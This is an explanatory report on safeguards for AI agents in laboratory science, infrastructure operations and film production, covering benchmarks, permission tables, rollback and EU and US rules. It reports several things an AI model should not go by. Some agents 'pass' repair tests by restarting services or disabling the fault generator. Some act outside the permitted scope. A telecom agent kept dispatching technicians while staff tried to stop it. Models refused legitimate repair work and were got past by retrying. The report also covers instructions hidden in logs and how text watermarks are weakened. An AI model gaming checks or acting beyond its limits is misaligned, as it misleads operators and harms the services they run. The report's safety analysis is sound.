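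Newer agents may be better at this kind of analysis. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude Opus 5 analysed raw data on the identity and purity of chemical samples in about 20 minutes. It put one sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the contract laboratory's 96.33%. This is promising, but it doesn't show how often the model would misread a difficult sample.

### Knowledge of laboratory safety

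An agent that plans experiments also needs to recognise hazards. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, in which they had to identify hidden dangers and respond to high-stakes situations. Every model made mistakes, and the models adapted poorly to complex scenarios. Additional training improved the smaller models considerably, but other methods helped surprisingly little.

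Newer models would probably score higher, but even a perfect score would be a weak guarantee of safety. A model can correctly answer a question about mixing two chemicals, then overlook the same hazard in a long procedure. It also cannot smell a leak or see that a bottle is mislabeled. *LabSafety Bench* recommends choosing models that score well and always keeping them under human supervision.

### Valid results and limits on hazardous work

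A scientific agent therefore needs two main safety guarantees: that its important results are valid, and that neither the agent nor anyone following its advice does hazardous work without proper controls.

A sandbox can stop faulty simulation code from damaging the laboratory's other computers, but it doesn't stop an agent from including a false finding or a dangerous protocol in a report. A false finding does harm when people believe it, and a student who follows a dangerous protocol could release a toxic gas even if the agent never used an instrument.

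Software can prevent some of the errors that lead to wrong scientific conclusions, but no exact rule can ensure that a conclusion is valid. Luebbert describes a test in which agents had to retrieve genetic sequences from a virus database, and even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build reliable datasets. When the agents could use an ordinary retrieval program, which always handles the same request in the same way, their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. A person or a separate experiment still has to check interpretations.

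The controls on hazardous work depend on what the agent can do. If it only computes, its provider can limit who gets help with dangerous subjects. TNW's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* (2026) reports that Anthropic is building a programme to give vetted scientists access. If the agent runs instruments, the laboratory can also enforce physical limits.

### Safeguards first or faster automation

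Tang and colleagues argue in *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) that safeguards should come before greater autonomy. They say the risk depends on whether the user means harm, the field of science, and how the agent's actions affect the outside world, so an agent can be dangerous even if its user has good intentions. They call for regulating the people involved, aligning the agent with safe behaviour, and taking account of feedback from the environment. In a chemistry laboratory, this could mean that only trained staff may use the agent, that it refuses to design poisons, and that a pressure sensor can stop a reaction.

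The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists this argument alongside a proposal that goes further, from Bengio and colleagues, who favour a scientific AI that explains and predicts but does not act independently. This would remove the risk of an agent misusing an instrument, though people could still follow the AI's bad advice.

The case for faster automation is that slow research also does harm, especially to patients waiting for treatments. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Jonah Cool of Anthropic described agents that take over slow analysis, coordination and experiments so that people can make the discoveries. Human Progress reports that one self-driving laboratory yielded more knowledge about certain chemical reactions in five days than researchers typically gain in six months. At that time, however, most such laboratories were custom-built demonstrations that ran experiments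 chosen partly because they were easy to automate.

Some safeguards slow the work much more than others. A chemist who had to approve each of the 21 experiments the A-Lab ran each day would have little time for anything else, but a fixed limit on temperature takes no time. Checks on validity may save time, since the A-Lab finished its experiments in 17 days but the argument about what it had made lasted far longer. The evidence therefore favours putting Tang and colleagues' safeguards in place first, as long as most of them are enforced limits and people approve experiments in batches.

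### Permissions and checks for the electrolyte task

The chemist should first write down what counts as success, such as how well an electrolyte conducts at −20°C. Otherwise the agent can adjust the goal to suit its results. The agent's permissions should depend on whether it has access to an instrument. The following rules are inferred from the trials, none of which tested this task.

| What the agent uses | While it only computes | Once it controls an instrument |
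|---|---|---|
| Papers and simulations | Read freely; run code in a sandbox within a budget | The same, with no direct connection between the sandbox and the instrument |
| Unpublished data | Read this project's data only, through a service that may not train on them | The same |
| Research record | Add every result, including failures; mark errors but delete nothing | The instrument saves raw measurements that the agent cannot change |
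| Decisions to drop a family of electrolytes | Recommend; the chemist decides | The same |
| Procedures | Draft for a trained person to review | Run only batches that the chemist has approved |
| Substances and conditions | Suggest only materials from an approved list | The instrument's controller blocks other materials, larger quantities and higher temperatures |
| Stopping | Stop when the budget runs out | Sensors and anyone in the room can also stop the work |

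The rule about dropping a family comes from the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents abandoned promising ideas after weak tests. The record of failures matters because published papers often omit failed results, a gap that Gottweis and colleagues list among Co-Scientist's limitations. Without that record, an agent might spend a week on an electrolyte that a colleague ruled out last year.

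Suppose that ten of 1,000 candidates are better than the electrolyte in use today. A simulation recognises 80% of the good ones but also wrongly passes 5% of the rest. The share of its selections that are good is then

(10 × 0.8) / (10 × 0.8 + 990 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

The agent would recommend about 58 electrolytes, of which only eight would be good. If the chemist tested those 58 by another method with the same error rates but independent mistakes, about 72% of the ones that passed would be good. Rerunning the original simulation would mostly repeat its mistakes and leave the share of good ones near 14%.

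The chemist can also hide some electrolytes of known performance among the candidates to see whether the agent ranks them correctly. The chemist should choose these using the laboratory's own unpublished measurements, since the model may have been trained on published ones. Someone other than the agent should interpret the finalists' measurements and check whether a contaminated sample or a known mixture could explain them.

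Physical tests bring hazards that the simulations did not. A common battery salt, lithium hexafluorophosphate, can release toxic hydrogen fluoride when exposed to moisture, and many electrolyte solvents catch fire easily. The instrument should work in a dry, sealed chamber and shut down if the humidity rises, whether or not the agent has detected the danger. The chemist can approve a batch of 20 small tests in the afternoon and let them run overnight, with someone on call who can reach the laboratory. If the agent proposes a new salt during the night, it has to wait until the chemist can review the request in the morning.

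## Simulations and live operation of infrastructure agents

Infrastructure agents have to work quickly, on systems that other people are using. A chemist can leave an agent's request for a new salt until the morning, but a shop loses sales for as long as its web service is down. Some infrastructure agents run computer services, such as clouds, networks and databases. Others control physical services, such as power, water, cooling and transport. Engineers can often restart a program or restore an old setting within minutes, but they cannot undo a flood or an explosion.

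### Short plans with wide effects

Operating either kind of service is a loop of detection, diagnosis, repair and confirmation. Suppose an online shop's customers suddenly cannot pay. An alert about failed payments starts the agent (detection). It reads the logs and recent changes, and finds that a new version of the payment program has the wrong database address (diagnosis). It restores the previous version (repair), then checks that payments work and keep working (confirmation).

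The plan is short, but a mistake in it could affect every customer. An agent that can change a setting on a thousand servers therefore needs tighter limits than one that runs a sixty-step analysis in a sandbox.

### Diagnosis and repair in simulated systems

Two 2025 test suites, AIOpsLab and ITBench, test agents on running systems instead of asking them about saved logs. AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research suite that *RIVA* (2026) uses for its experiments, sets up cloud services, creates faults and generates user traffic. It then tests whether agents can detect a fault, find the faulty part, diagnose the cause and make the repair. ITBench also covers security, compliance and financial operations, as *The Last Human Gate* (2026) notes.

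Agents can pass some of these tests without fixing anything. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a loop that only restarts programs can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, because restarting clears the alert even though the defect remains. In both suites, an agent can also find the program that creates the fault and switch it off, which is impossible in a real outage.

SREGym hides that program and offers 90 problems, some with harmless disturbances in the background. The agent first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades against a checklist. The agent then attempts a repair, and software checks whether the system has recovered. The table gives the success rates, with the rates under background disturbances in brackets.

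| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% (62.6%) | 75.6% (76.3%) | 60.7% (53.7%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% (59.3%) | 63.7% (61.9%) | 53.3% (45.9%) |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% (51.5%) | 78.5% (61.1%) | 54.8% (39.6%) |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% (38.1%) | 40.4% (41.9%) | 27.4% (26.7%) |

When it used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, repaired more failures than it correctly diagnosed. Even after a wrong diagnosis, it repaired the failure 62% of the time on a quiet system, partly because it can undo a failed attempt and try again. Restarting a program may also clear the symptoms of a fault that the agent has misunderstood. Clearing the symptoms is useful during an outage, but an engineer still needs to find the cause before it leads to another outage.

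An agent can diagnose a problem with read access alone, but it needs write access to repair it. The agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before making their first change. A company can therefore get much of an agent's help without letting it change anything, as with the read-only site reliability agent in the study by Pan and colleagues.

The agents did worst on kinds of failure that the older suites lack. Claude Code succeeded at both diagnosis and repair 60.8% of the time on problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but 28.2% of the time on the new kinds. In one problem, a faulty disk caused occasional errors, and every agent that Clark and colleagues examined blamed the application. In another kind of failure, a brief overload made programs resend their requests so often that the system stayed overloaded. Agents found one of the two causes but never both.

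Newer models would probably score higher on the same problems, but they are still far from reliable on a stricter test. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of models and agent software on 20 human-written tasks in realistic business applications. The best combination passed 64.3% of its attempts. An agent passes only if the service recovers under continuing traffic and the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the original trigger. It must also leave protected data intact and stay within the permitted part of the system. For example, an agent would fail if it emptied a queue of unprocessed orders to make a shop faster.

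Some models' safeguards against cyberattacks also blocked legitimate repair work. Fu and colleagues usually got past a refusal by trying again, and counted a failure if the model still refused after three retries. During a real outage, the operator needs another way to restore the service if the model refuses.

### Harm from wrong repairs

Under a pass rate, an agent that does nothing gets the same score as one that makes the outage worse. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) therefore measures collateral damage, defined as the share of previously healthy services that get worse after a repair. A language model acting directly restored the system in 64% of trials and caused 25.6% collateral damage. Fixed rules restored it in 66% of trials and caused 19.8% collateral damage. Limiting the model to a fixed set of actions reduced its collateral damage to 14.2%.

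That last result supports narrow repair tools, but 14.2% is still high. In a system with twenty healthy services, nearly three would get worse. A fixed set of actions prevents an agent from inventing a dangerous command, but the agent can still restart the wrong service.

Agents can also make such mistakes after a correct diagnosis. Fu and colleagues cite *R2Act*, in which agents chose an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. They also cite *DBA-Bench*, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. The gap may be especially large for databases because a bad repair can destroy records as well as interrupt a service.

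Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured harm over longer periods in *SRE-Marathon*. They gave agents a live simulated system for about 90 minutes and introduced roughly sixty faults, many of them overlapping. The software ran the agent every two minutes, for up to 110 seconds each time. The agent kept its notes between runs and had to work out from a stream of alerts which problems were connected.

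Agents repaired at most 2.3% of faults while the faults were active, and a set of fixed rules repaired 2.4%. The best agent correctly located 49.1% of the faults. These repair rates are a poor guide to ordinary operations because about six faults were active at once, each for only four to twelve minutes. The tests also used inexpensive models, and each run cost less than $8. In runs with only five faults, one agent found and repaired 16.7% of them, but those runs differed in other ways.

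The measures of harm are more useful. Tian and colleagues compared the number of slow or failed user requests with the number when nobody intervened. Four of the nine agent designs increased slow or failed requests by 24% to 51% with Kimi K2.5 but reduced them by 6% to 23% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each figure averages only three runs, but the reversal is a good reason to repeat safety tests after changing the model.

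Agents also acted outside the affected part of the system. In the worst case, 34.9% of an agent's actions were outside it, though no agent attempted an operation on the forbidden list, such as reading protected passwords. A list of forbidden commands therefore isn't enough. The software that carries out a repair also needs information on which services the current incident involves.

### Google's data-centre cooling

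Google's cooling system is an early, well-documented example of AI controlling physical equipment. It uses neural networks that predict temperature and energy use, not a language model, so it is not an agent in the sense used here. Most of its safeguards would work just as well for an agent, because they don't depend on how the software chooses its actions.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. Software in the cloud receives readings from thousands of sensors and predicts the effects of possible changes to the cooling equipment. It discards low-confidence actions and, from the rest, chooses the one that is predicted to use the least energy within the operators' safety limits. The data centre's local control system checks the instruction against its own limits before carrying it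 out.

Cooling can continue even if the AI fails. The local check can block a bad instruction even when the cloud software is faulty. If the AI breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also take over at any time, and the equipment then returns smoothly to the ordinary rules it followed before the AI.

Google had first used the AI only to make recommendations. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), this saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling, but operators found the recommendations took too much work to carry out. Direct control saved about 30% on average after nine months. Google restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings in this mode, which probably explains part of the difference.

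These results show that a company can replace approval of each action with enforced limits and a reliable fallback. They are weaker evidence that doing so is safe, because Gamble and Gao report energy savings but not how often the fallbacks were needed. Cooling also changes slowly enough for a five-minute control cycle, but protective equipment on a power grid may have to disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, which leaves no time for a language model to deliberate.

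### Power grids and telecom networks

Predictive models are already common close to physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the example of devices with built-in models that predict changes in a grid's frequency. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical processes. Language models typically work further from the equipment, on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the control system. Results from a grid's predictive models are therefore weak evidence of whether a language model could safely operate the grid.

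Telecom networks are partly software, so agents can work on them much as they would on a cloud service. *OperAID* (Fu et al., 2026) checks agents' repairs on a live 5G core, the central software that connects phones to the network. It has only three tasks, too few to estimate how often an agent would fail in a national network. A telecom agent can also create work for people in the field. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) mentions an Australian company's agent that kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

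### Bounded impact

An operator needs assurance that one bad action cannot bring down the whole service. Staged release, which tries a change on a few servers first, provides that assurance only if those servers handle enough traffic to reveal a fault. If a bad change makes one request in 1,000 fail, a trial of 1,000 requests has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of producing no failures. With 5,000 requests, the chance falls below 1%.

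Some changes cannot be staged this way. If every server uses the same database, deleting a table affects all of them at once. The operator has to test such a change on a copy, and may need to prevent the agent from making it.

Rate limits restrict how much an agent can do before someone notices a problem. If the shop has 100 servers and the agent may restart two every ten minutes, it can restart about six in half an hour. The limit has to cover all of the agent's runs together. SRE-Marathon enforces limits on each run, but an agent that runs every two minutes and may restart five servers per run could still make 150 restarts in an hour.

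An independent interlock prevents a dangerous state regardless of what the agent requests. In a water plant, a pressure switch that shares no software or sensors with the agent can stop a pump. In the web shop, a separate program can block a server shutdown if too few healthy servers would remain. An interlock gives little protection if the agent can change the threshold that triggers it.

### Fast recovery

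Rollback returns a system to an earlier version, and engineers need to rehearse it before they rely on it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* reports that when a language model's repair failed its health check, rollback worked only 55% of the time. A system that first tried each action and its reversal in a sandbox raised this to 90%.

According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a full recovery may need the old settings, compatible versions of tools, and steps for reversing changes to stored data. The paper concerns updates to agents themselves, but the same list applies to a web service. Restoring the old version of the payment program may fail if the new version has already changed the database format. Restoring the whole database to its state at noon would delete every order placed since then.

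An agent can also destroy the means of recovery, for example by deleting old versions to free disk space. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that rollback cannot undo physical harm, so operators have to prevent or compensate for it. It also warns that people may monitor an agent less carefully if they expect to be able to reverse its mistakes.

Little research addresses rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that reverse outside effects, such as payments and deletions, were rarer still. Infrastructure agents have an advantage because operators of computer services already keep old versions and backups to recover from human mistakes.

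### Safe behaviour when the agent fails

An agent may crash, lose its connection or run out of time halfway through a repair. For the web service, the safest response is usually to finish or reverse the current change, block any new ones and call an engineer. A useful precedent is the timed change used by network engineers, in which a router goes back to its old settings unless someone confirms the new ones within a few minutes. This also helps if a bad setting cuts off the engineer's own connection.

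Stopping physical equipment may be unsafe. Servers could overheat if their cooling system switched off, so Google's system falls back to ordinary automatic control. Staff also need to know how to run the equipment by hand. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode these skills, which could leave staff unable to take over.

The stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation. Staff at the Australian telecom company needed a way to block new orders in the dispatch system even if the agent kept sending them. Separate software can do this by withdrawing the agent's access, as long as engineers have their own access to the equipment.

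### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

CISA published its guidance on operational technology in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to make sure every process can return to conventional automation or manual control. It also favours sending data out of the control network over giving an AI system permanent access to that network.

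This voluntary guidance is stricter than Google's design, which acts without approval. CISA's concerns include facts invented by language models, delays, and problems that grow before operators notice them. These concerns justify more caution with a language model than with a system that adjusts cooling within a narrow range, but they do not show that a person must approve every small, reversible adjustment. CISA also recommends safety thresholds that require a person's involvement only when something changes.

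Later guidance covers agents more generally. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies including CISA, recommends phased deployment, rollback, and separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. It says that high-stakes actions should require both agreement among several agents and a person's approval, and that agents must not change their own privileges. The agency's summary of the guidance (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises limiting agents to low-risk tasks, which would exclude many repairs to live systems. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, written for Australian government bodies, also calls for kill switches and recovery to the last known safe state.

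The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. One example is a system that monitors water pressure to protect a plant, so an agent that manages a water plant's pressure alarms probably qualifies. An agent that repairs an ordinary shop's website probably does not. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, among other duties. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

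### Permissions for the web-service task

The shop has to decide which repairs the agent may make before an engineer responds. Suppose an outage costs €1,000 a minute and an engineer takes ten minutes to approve a change, so waiting costs €10,000. If the agent wrongly restores an old version 5% of the time, and each mistake adds five minutes to the outage, the expected cost of acting at once is €250. But if a database repair has a 2% chance of destroying records worth €1 million, its expected cost is €20,000, so the agent should wait.

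These figures are invented, but the comparison suggests approving routine repairs in advance and leaving the database to engineers. One agent can investigate with read-only access and submit a repair request that names an action, a service and a version. Ordinary software checks the request against the rules below and carries it out if it complies. The agent never gets a general command line on the live servers.

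| What the agent uses | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Logs and measurements | Read those for the failed service and the services it depends on, with passwords and customer details removed; treat all text in them as data |
| Restarts | Restart one server at a time, at most six an hour, and only while enough healthy servers remain |
| Previous versions | Restore the last working version on 5% of servers, then on the rest if payments recover; engineers must have rehearsed the reversal |
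| Settings and new code | Test in a sandbox and propose; an engineer approves |
| Database | Read its condition; no changes to records, tables or backups |
| Other services | Report problems; no changes |
| Access rights, alerts and audit trail | No changes; separate software records every request |
| Memory | Keep a history of past incidents; fetch the current map of servers each time |
| Stopping | Call an engineer after two failed repairs, ten minutes without recovery, or any refusal by the model |

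When payments fail, the shop's monitoring software both calls an engineer and starts the agent. The agent finds a wrong database address in the new version and requests a return to the previous version. The checking software confirms that both versions can use the same database format, then restores the old version on five of the 100 servers. If test payments succeed there, it restores the rest. The monitoring software, not the agent, determines whether the service has recovered, and it checks again after a restart and half an hour later.

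If the old version also fails, the agent may try one more permitted repair before it must stop. It cannot experiment with the database while the engineer is on the way. An instruction hidden in the logs might trick it into requesting a needless restart, but the limits on its actions keep most of the shop running.

The shop should introduce these permissions gradually. It can first let the agent diagnose live incidents with read-only access and compare its proposed repairs with what engineers do. The trial should include false alarms, where the right response is to change nothing. After that, the agent can carry out restarts and rollbacks, with engineers approving each one. Even after 100 harmless repairs in a row, the true rate of harmful repairs could still be about 3%, so the shop should keep the rate limits and staged release after it stops requiring approval.

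## Studies of creative agents and the people who use them

As long as someone controls what is released and what the work costs, creative agents can experiment much more freely than infrastructure agents, because a bad draft harms nobody outside the studio.

### From a single clip to a whole film

A video generator makes one clip per call. In the next call, it has no record of a character's face or coat unless someone supplies one. A creative agent divides the story into scenes and shots, chooses a generator or editing tool for each, supplies the same character designs every time, and revises the results after criticism.

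*FilmAgent* (2025) assigns the jobs of a film crew to several agents, which work on a virtual 3D set. A screenwriter agent drafts the dialogue, positions and actions. A director agent criticises the draft, the screenwriter revises it, and the director checks the new version. In one case, the director replaced an unsuitable action with one that better conveyed a character's surprise. Actor agents then check the script against their characters' profiles. Cinematographer agents debate where to put the camera, and the director settles any disagreement. All this happens before filming, when changes are easy to make, but it cannot catch problems that are visible only in the filmed shot.

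Generated video has a further problem, because a character's appearance can change from clip to clip. If each shot had a 95% chance of showing the character correctly, and errors were independent, a film of 30 shots would have only about a 21% chance of being right throughout. *Better Call CineCrew* (2026) describes a system that tries to prevent such errors in four steps:

1. It builds a library of reusable assets, such as character designs.
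2. It turns the story into a written plan that specifies the action, the staging and the details of each clip. The plan also lists props that must not change and links between shots, so a lamp that is lit in one shot can stay lit in the next.
3. For each clip, it generates a still image first and then calls a tool to make the video.
4. It reviews the clips, records each fault, and regenerates only the clips that need it before assembling the film.

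The written plan also makes revision easier. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that changing an event can invalidate several scenes, whereas changing the camera leaves the story and assets intact. The plan also helps people trace faults. If a character's coat is the wrong colour in every shot, the fault is probably in the design, but if it is wrong in one shot, only that clip needs replacing.

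### Adobe's creative agent

Adobe, which makes Photoshop and the video editor Premiere, offers a commercial creative agent. According to Adobe's *Introducing Firefly AI Assistant* (2026), a user describes a result and the assistant carries out the steps across several Adobe programs. It keeps context between sessions and learns the user's preferred tools and styles. The user can step in at any point, and the results can still be edited because the assistant works with Adobe's file formats. It can also send work to reviewers and apply the changes the user wants.

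In June, Adobe (2026) added tools that create storyboards, generate video from them and assemble footage into a first cut. It also began a private trial of two kinds of project memory. "Elements" saves characters, locations and objects for reuse, and "Projects" keeps a project's assets and history together. They serve much the same purpose as CineCrew's library, but Adobe gave no measurements of how consistent the results are.

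Both announcements emphasise the user's control, but neither describes a step where the user must approve spending or publication. In Adobe's example of preparing a picture for social media, the assistant crops it, adapts it to each platform and saves the files to the user's storage, leaving the user to post them.

PPC Land's *Luma launches AI agents that handle full creative projects end to end* (2026) describes a competitor that instead built its agents on a single system for text, images, video and sound. Luma argues that chains of specialised models lose context between steps. A single system could help with consistency, but it might also make it harder for a studio to replace one weak component. Neither company has published a comparison that would settle the question.

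### What artists and writers want to control

*Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) studied how writers responded to AI co-writing systems that resembled either agents or tools. The writers described explicit control, implicit control and control over the writing process, which came from being able to keep working in their usual way. Writers who rely on chance or begin without a firm plan may willingly give up some control. A fixed series of approvals would suit some of these writers badly, so it makes sense to let users choose which steps they review.

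People can feel in control of the process without feeling that they are the author. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) tested a tool that lets creative users influence a model's assumptions before it generates anything. Participants' average ratings were 4.09 for agency (the sense of directing what happens) and 3.89 for control, but only 2.75 for authorship. Ownership averaged 3.22, and opinions on it were sharply divided. Of the six people who rated both control and authorship, five rated authorship lower, by 0.75 to 1.25 points. Six people are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result is a reason not to assume that extra approval buttons will make a film feel like the director's own work.

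*PaintCopilot* (2026) studied a painting assistant in more natural conditions. After an hour-long session, participants, including three professional artists, used it in their own practice for two weeks and then gave half-hour interviews. They tried it on new subjects and styles, although it had been trained mainly on portraits. A short laboratory task could easily miss such experimentation.

Evidence on speed and quality comes mainly from the people who build these systems. *Mind-of-Director* (2026) reports making previsualisations, which are rough 3D versions of scenes, in about 25 minutes per idea, and its human evaluators rated them highly. But that time covers one automated pass, whereas a conventional film team revises many times. It excludes the time a director would spend changing the result, which is when much of the artistic work happens.

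### Better individual work, less variety

AI can improve each person's work while making the whole collection less varied. In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser gave some writers plot ideas from a language model. The ideas made individual stories more creative but also more alike, as *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) recounts. Suppose five writers produce five different stories that readers rate 6 out of 10. With AI help, each story might get a 7, but four of them could be about a lighthouse keeper.

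Researchers can measure this by converting each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. A common measure of how alike two stories are is

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

where **a** and **b** are their embeddings. The value is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The average over all pairs describes the collection, which no reader could judge from one story.

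Later research found similar effects beyond story writing. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites a study by Anderson and colleagues in which people's ideas became more similar when they used ChatGPT. Switching to another model may not help much, because different models also tend to produce similar work, which *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) calls the "Artificial Hivemind" effect.

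However, the loss of variety can be avoided. *Diverse AI Personas* extended the 2024 experiment by having a model write 300 plots while playing ten different characters. Writers who used these plots produced stories about as varied as those written without AI, with some evidence of greater variety when each writer saw only one plot. This supports the view that uniform use of AI causes much of the problem. The remedy may not work for millions of users, since they could all end up with the same ten characters.

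There is much less evidence on creative agents than on generators. In most studies of whether AI makes creative work more alike, people received ideas or text from a model and did the rest themselves. An agent that also chooses the character designs, music and camera angles could make films more alike in many more ways, but the experiments on stories did not test this. The user studies are small, and none followed a studio through the making of a complete film. Usage records add little because arts tools make up a tiny share of public MCP downloads.

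### Rights, provenance and control

The most serious harm from a creative agent usually falls on people other than its user. The agent might copy an illustrator's character, imitate an actor's voice or use a song without a licence. Software can require a licence or consent record for every file that enters the project, but there is no exact rule for deciding whether a new character looks too much like somebody else's, so a person has to check the work before release.

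Provenance protects audiences from being misled about how a film was made and helps the studio trace a disputed image. The maker's control is important because a film can be legal and honestly labelled without being the film the director wanted.

Saved versions let users undo most creative steps until publication. However, users cannot recover the money spent generating a useless clip, and a studio cannot reliably take back an unreleased script once an agent has uploaded it to an outside service.

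### How content credentials and watermarks work

Content credentials are signed metadata stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The most widely used standard, C2PA, came from an industry coalition. When software exports a film, it records whether AI generated or changed the content, calculates a short fingerprint of the file, and signs both with a private key. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature and see whether the content has changed since it was signed.

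ChannelNews' *AI Act* explains that exporting, converting, screenshotting or reposting a file can remove the credentials. A valid signature shows who made the statement about the film but doesn't prove that the statement is true.

A watermark is part of the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, slightly changes an image's pixels or a recording's frequencies in ways that a detector can pick up but people cannot. According to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), such marks can survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots. They carry less information than metadata, and a detector may recognise only one company's marks.

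Text watermarks are more fragile. The model uses a secret key to slightly favour certain words over others with a similar meaning. If the key favours half of all possible words, an unmarked text of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words, give or take seven, and would very rarely reach 130 by chance. But if someone rewrites half of a marked text with 130 favoured words, the expected number falls to 115, which about one in 50 unmarked texts would reach by chance. A detector would then have to miss many marked texts or wrongly flag many unmarked ones. Infostart notes that translating a text into another language and back can also destroy the pattern.

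A film with no mark may still be AI-made, because few of the products in the AI Agent Index supported such marks and anyone can run an open model that adds none. Even a mark that survives does not show that an actor agreed to have their voice used.

### Marking duties in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to make their output detectable through machine-readable marks. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply, calls for at least two marks (signed metadata and an invisible watermark) because a process that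 removes one may leave the other.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how this applies to agents. Any text, images, sound or video that an agent generates for people must be marked, but its reasoning and web requests need not be. In film and animation, the duty covers only the final output, not drafts that stay inside the production process.

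A studio that uses Adobe's agent can largely leave the marking to Adobe. If the studio builds its own generative system and puts it into service under its own name, it may have to meet the provider's duties itself.

Professional users have a separate duty to label deep fakes, which are realistic images, sound or video that falsely appear authentic. The audience has to be able to see or hear the label, so a hidden watermark isn't enough. In the guidelines, talking mice in a cheese advertisement are an example of something that isn't a deep fake, so an animated film about invented animals probably doesn't need this label. Films that recreate real actors do need one, though a clearly artistic work can disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil the viewing.

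Labelling content does not give a studio permission to use someone's face, voice or work because, as the guidelines state, data protection and intellectual property rights still apply. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes a stricter rule that bans AI systems for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. That rule took effect on 2 December.

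### Copyright in the United States

US copyright protects only works created by humans. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register an image whose only listed author was a machine. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the case, as National Law Review's *OUTPUT v. INPUT* reports.

Copyright can protect part of a work that combines human and AI contributions. The US Copyright Office registered the text and arrangement of a graphic novel, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but excluded its AI-generated images. In January 2025, the Office concluded that prompts alone are unlikely to make someone the author of the output, because the system determines many of the final details. Repeated prompting doesn't necessarily change this.

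A director who only describes scenes and approves the results may therefore own less of the film than one who draws the characters and edits the shots. A record of who made each part would help the studio claim protection for the human contributions. The courts may still change which contributions qualify. Myers (2026) reports in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* that both sides in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a challenge to the Office's approach to AI-assisted work, have asked the court to decide the case without a trial.

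### Permissions for the film task

Suppose the two-minute animated film has 30 shots, each attempt at a shot costs €2, and one attempt in four is good enough. The agent would need four attempts per shot on average, for a total of €240. Changing the camera in one shot would cost about €8, but redesigning the main character after every shot is finished could cost another €240. The director should therefore approve the script and designs before the agent generates any video.

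About 6% of shots would still have no acceptable version after ten attempts. The agent should stop at that point and ask the director, who may prefer to simplify the shot.

| What the agent uses | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Script, designs and storyboard | Draft freely; propose changes to approved versions, but not make them |
| Source material | Use only files with a recorded licence; use no real person's face or voice without recorded consent |
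| Generators and editing tools | Use approved services only; send no unreleased material elsewhere |
| Versions | Save every version; delete nothing before release |
| Memory | Keep approved designs and style choices for this film only |
| Record | Software logs the source of each element and who changed it |
| Spending | Stay within the producer's budget and ten attempts per shot; ask before exceeding either or buying a licence |
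| Publication | Prepare the files; have no access to publishing accounts |

Spending and publication need separate approvals because they involve different risks and often different people. The producer can judge whether another €50 of animation is worthwhile before seeing the final cut, and the director can approve the cut without authorising more purchases. The payment tool should enforce the budget, and withholding the publishing passwords from the agent prevents it from releasing the film itself.

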